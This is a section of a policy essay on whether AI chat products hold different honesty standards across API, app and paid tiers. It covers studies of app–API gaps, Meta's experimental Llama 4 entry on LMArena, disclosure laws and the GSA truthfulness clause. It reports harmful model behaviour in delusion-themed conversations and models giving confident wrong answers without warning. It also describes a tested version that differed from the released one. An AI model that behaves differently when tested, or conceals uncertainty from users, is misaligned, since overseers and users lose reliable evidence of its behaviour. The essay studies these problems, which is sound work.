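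The app is sometimes safer than the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with models about delusions and conspiracy theories. Harmful behaviour from GPT-4o was nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT, and the app referred people to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and the app did worse than the API. Testing only the API would therefore have overstated harmful behaviour in ChatGPT with GPT-4o and understated it with GPT-5.

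Researchers have found gaps between app and API in other behaviour too. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports systematic differences in how Gemini and ChatGPT moderate sensitive statements, though this concerns refusal rather than abstention. In a German study of more than 24,000 answers, reported by The Decoder, ChatGPT's choice of news sources differed between the app and the API. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), models scored lower for hostility on personality tests taken through the API than through the app. Because the gaps vary in size and direction, testers can't correct an API result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

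### Meta's entry on the LMArena leaderboard

A tester can also receive a version that the public never gets. LMArena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had labelled "experimental" ranked second there, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the label, many people assumed it was the released version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

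LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena tightened its rules and, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer. The released version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

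Meta's substitution did not involve customer tiers, and the model it released to the public was less eager to please than the one it submitted for testing. But a company could use the same method on a test of honesty by submitting a model that readily abstains and releasing one that guesses. Meta's substitution was fairly easy to confirm because anyone could download the released model, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can download the model behind ChatGPT.

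### Reports on models and reports on products

AI companies publish safety reports called system cards with many of their models. The results generally describe the models, although the name suggests a report on the whole product, including its prompts, tools and filters. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gave hallucination rates with web search on and off, which is a step towards describing a product, but it didn't give separate rates for Free, Plus and Enterprise.

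Results for each model can still be a rough guide to plans. A reader could compare the figures for Luna and Sol, for example, but the comparison would not show the effects of the app's system prompt and would soon go out of date.

A model card would have to give results for each plan, with the live prompt and tools switched on, to reveal a double standard. It would also have to count hedged errors, confident errors and abstentions separately.

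### What the disclosure rules would reveal

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its transparency chapter, companies document each model and the channels through which they distribute it, such as an API or a subscription, but they don't have to record how the model's behaviour differs between channels. The EU's AI Office can ask for the documents, and businesses that build on the model, such as a clinic with an app for patients, can get information about its capabilities and limitations. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing any of this, so the clinic's patients may not see it.

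The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and focuses on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI. These don't include a model confidently giving the wrong dose. An official could perhaps discover a difference between tiers while investigating something else, but officials wouldn't routinely find one through the code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar gap, because it doesn't require developers to publish error rates or abstention rates for a model or a plan. Developers of the largest models must publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The biggest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which means events that could kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Because the law covers only models trained with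 very large amounts of computation, a small model on a free plan could fall outside it.

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December 2026, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which might catch a dangerous model but not a later change to an app's system prompt. The revised FRONTIER Act wouldn't set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act has the best chance of exposing a double standard, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could compare the settings of two products directly if asked to. But under all three proposals, evaluators would be looking for dangerous abilities and would have little reason to compare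 how many caveats each product gives.

### The US government as a customer

The federal government has set a standard for when the language models it buys must acknowledge uncertainty. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which restricts agencies to language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must be truthful about facts and "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

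Under that wording, whether a model must acknowledge uncertainty depends on the evidence, not on the model's confidence. If studies disagree about a dose, the model has to mention the disagreement. If a model invents someone's birthday, it breaks the rule on truthfulness but arguably not the one on uncertainty, because reliable information about the date exists. The memo also sets no confidence threshold. OpenAI's own guideline on expressing uncertainty is stricter here because it covers the model's doubts and the stakes.

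Language models can't certify facts, but their internal probabilities help to separate right answers from wrong ones, as Steyvers and colleagues showed. A duty to acknowledge uncertainty requires no more than that. Lawfare, a website on law and security, goes too far when it objects that the models have no mechanism for determining whether something is true.

Under the memo, agencies must put the principles into new contracts for language models and should add them to existing ones where practicable. They should also make the main requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) added the memo to its purchasing rules in May. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

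The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, turned the principles into a contract clause whose strength changed with each draft. The March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, and the June draft required them to ensure it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final version calls for "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It also says the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty", but it isn't clear whether "reasonable efforts" qualifies that duty too.

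The clause took effect on 19 October and overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking will follow. It gives the government three things that no ChatGPT user has:

- a right to run automated tests of the model's truthfulness
- notice within seven days of any material change that makes its output less truthful
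- a contractual right to suspend its use at any time

This is a documented difference between customers, as commentators predicted, but it concerns what the customer can demand and find out. There is no public evidence that the models agencies use flag uncertainty more often than those everyone else uses. If a supplier sells the same model to both, the public may benefit from the government's tests without seeing the results.

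Vought's memo also lets agencies go beyond the basic documents and request the system prompts that govern how a model responds when information is incomplete, as well as the model's scores for honesty on ambiguous questions. Those are the right things to request, but they would describe only the agency's product. Finding a double standard would require the same information about the consumer app.

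### Publishing error rates by plan

The most useful way to make any difference between tiers easier to see would be for companies to publish, for each plan, how often the model declines to answer and how often it is wrong when it gives no warning. In the example at the start of this section, the second figure is 18% for the app that marks 40 guesses and 37% for the one that marks none, a difference the nurse can't see from the wording of the answers.

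Companies could choose easy questions or train their models on the test. An outside body could prevent some of this by setting the same questions for every plan and replacing them regularly. Small differences take many questions to detect. If Luna gives faulty answers 3.8% of the time and Sol 3.2%, a tester needs about 15,000 questions on each plan to have a good chance of telling them apart. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, and at that pace each plan would take 12 or 13 days. The company could ask all the questions in an afternoon, although someone would still have to mark the answers.

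Published rates also go out of date whenever a company changes a model, which is a reason to combine them with notices.

### Notice of changed defaults

OpenAI's notes on product changes, such as the one about caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, would be more useful with figures from before and after each change. Businesses would also benefit from a period when both the old and new versions are available. A hospital, for example, could test both with its own questions. The GSA's June draft would have given agencies up to 30 days of overlap, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

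The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) objected to the draft's absolute duty to report material changes, and BSA, a software trade group, wanted the notice requirements revised. Their concern is reasonable, because companies change their products often and few customers would read a notice about every adjustment. Requiring notice only when a change moves the error or abstention rate by more than a set amount would mean fewer notices. The rule would also have to require testing, because a company can't report a loss of truthfulness that it hasn't measured.

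### Tests on the live product

Pu and colleagues want regulators to make companies offer an API that reproduces the consumer product, so that researchers can test what patients use. But a company could treat the researchers' channel differently from the app, much as Meta gave LMArena a different model, so researchers would still need to check some results from ordinary accounts. They can already do this on a small scale. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) compared the response quality of free and paid plans. But Wang and colleagues point out that companies' terms may restrict automated use of their apps, even for research. A regulator could protect researchers who send queries at a modest rate and collect no private data.

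Another dispute is over whether government tests should be secret. BSA asked the government to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones. A company can't easily fix a problem found by a secret test, but it can train a model to pass a public one. Publishing the method and some sample questions while keeping the rest private would address most of both concerns.

Personalisation is harder to account for. Memory, connected records and saved instructions all affect what the assistant says, so two people on the same plan may get different answers to the same question. Tests with fresh accounts would miss these differences.

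### A common minimum

A regulator could also require every product, free or paid, to meet the same minimum standard of honesty. The strongest objection is that someone has to decide what is true. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worries about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" because people disagree about what the phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that even the clause's wording about accuracy and uncertainty leaves some room for political pressure. A minimum standard would be safer if it covered only questions with settled answers, such as standard drug doses, and measured only whether the product's confidence matched its accuracy.

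A badly designed minimum would also make products worse. If a regulator counted caveats, companies would add one to everything. Suppose the regulator required that no more than 10% of answers without a warning be wrong. The app in the example could then leave warnings off only its 40 most certain answers, of which 36 are right, and would have to add them to the other 60. Many users would find that tiresome, and a weaker free model would need even more warnings. A company might prefer to stop answering medical questions, so the regulator would also need to track how often products decline to answer.
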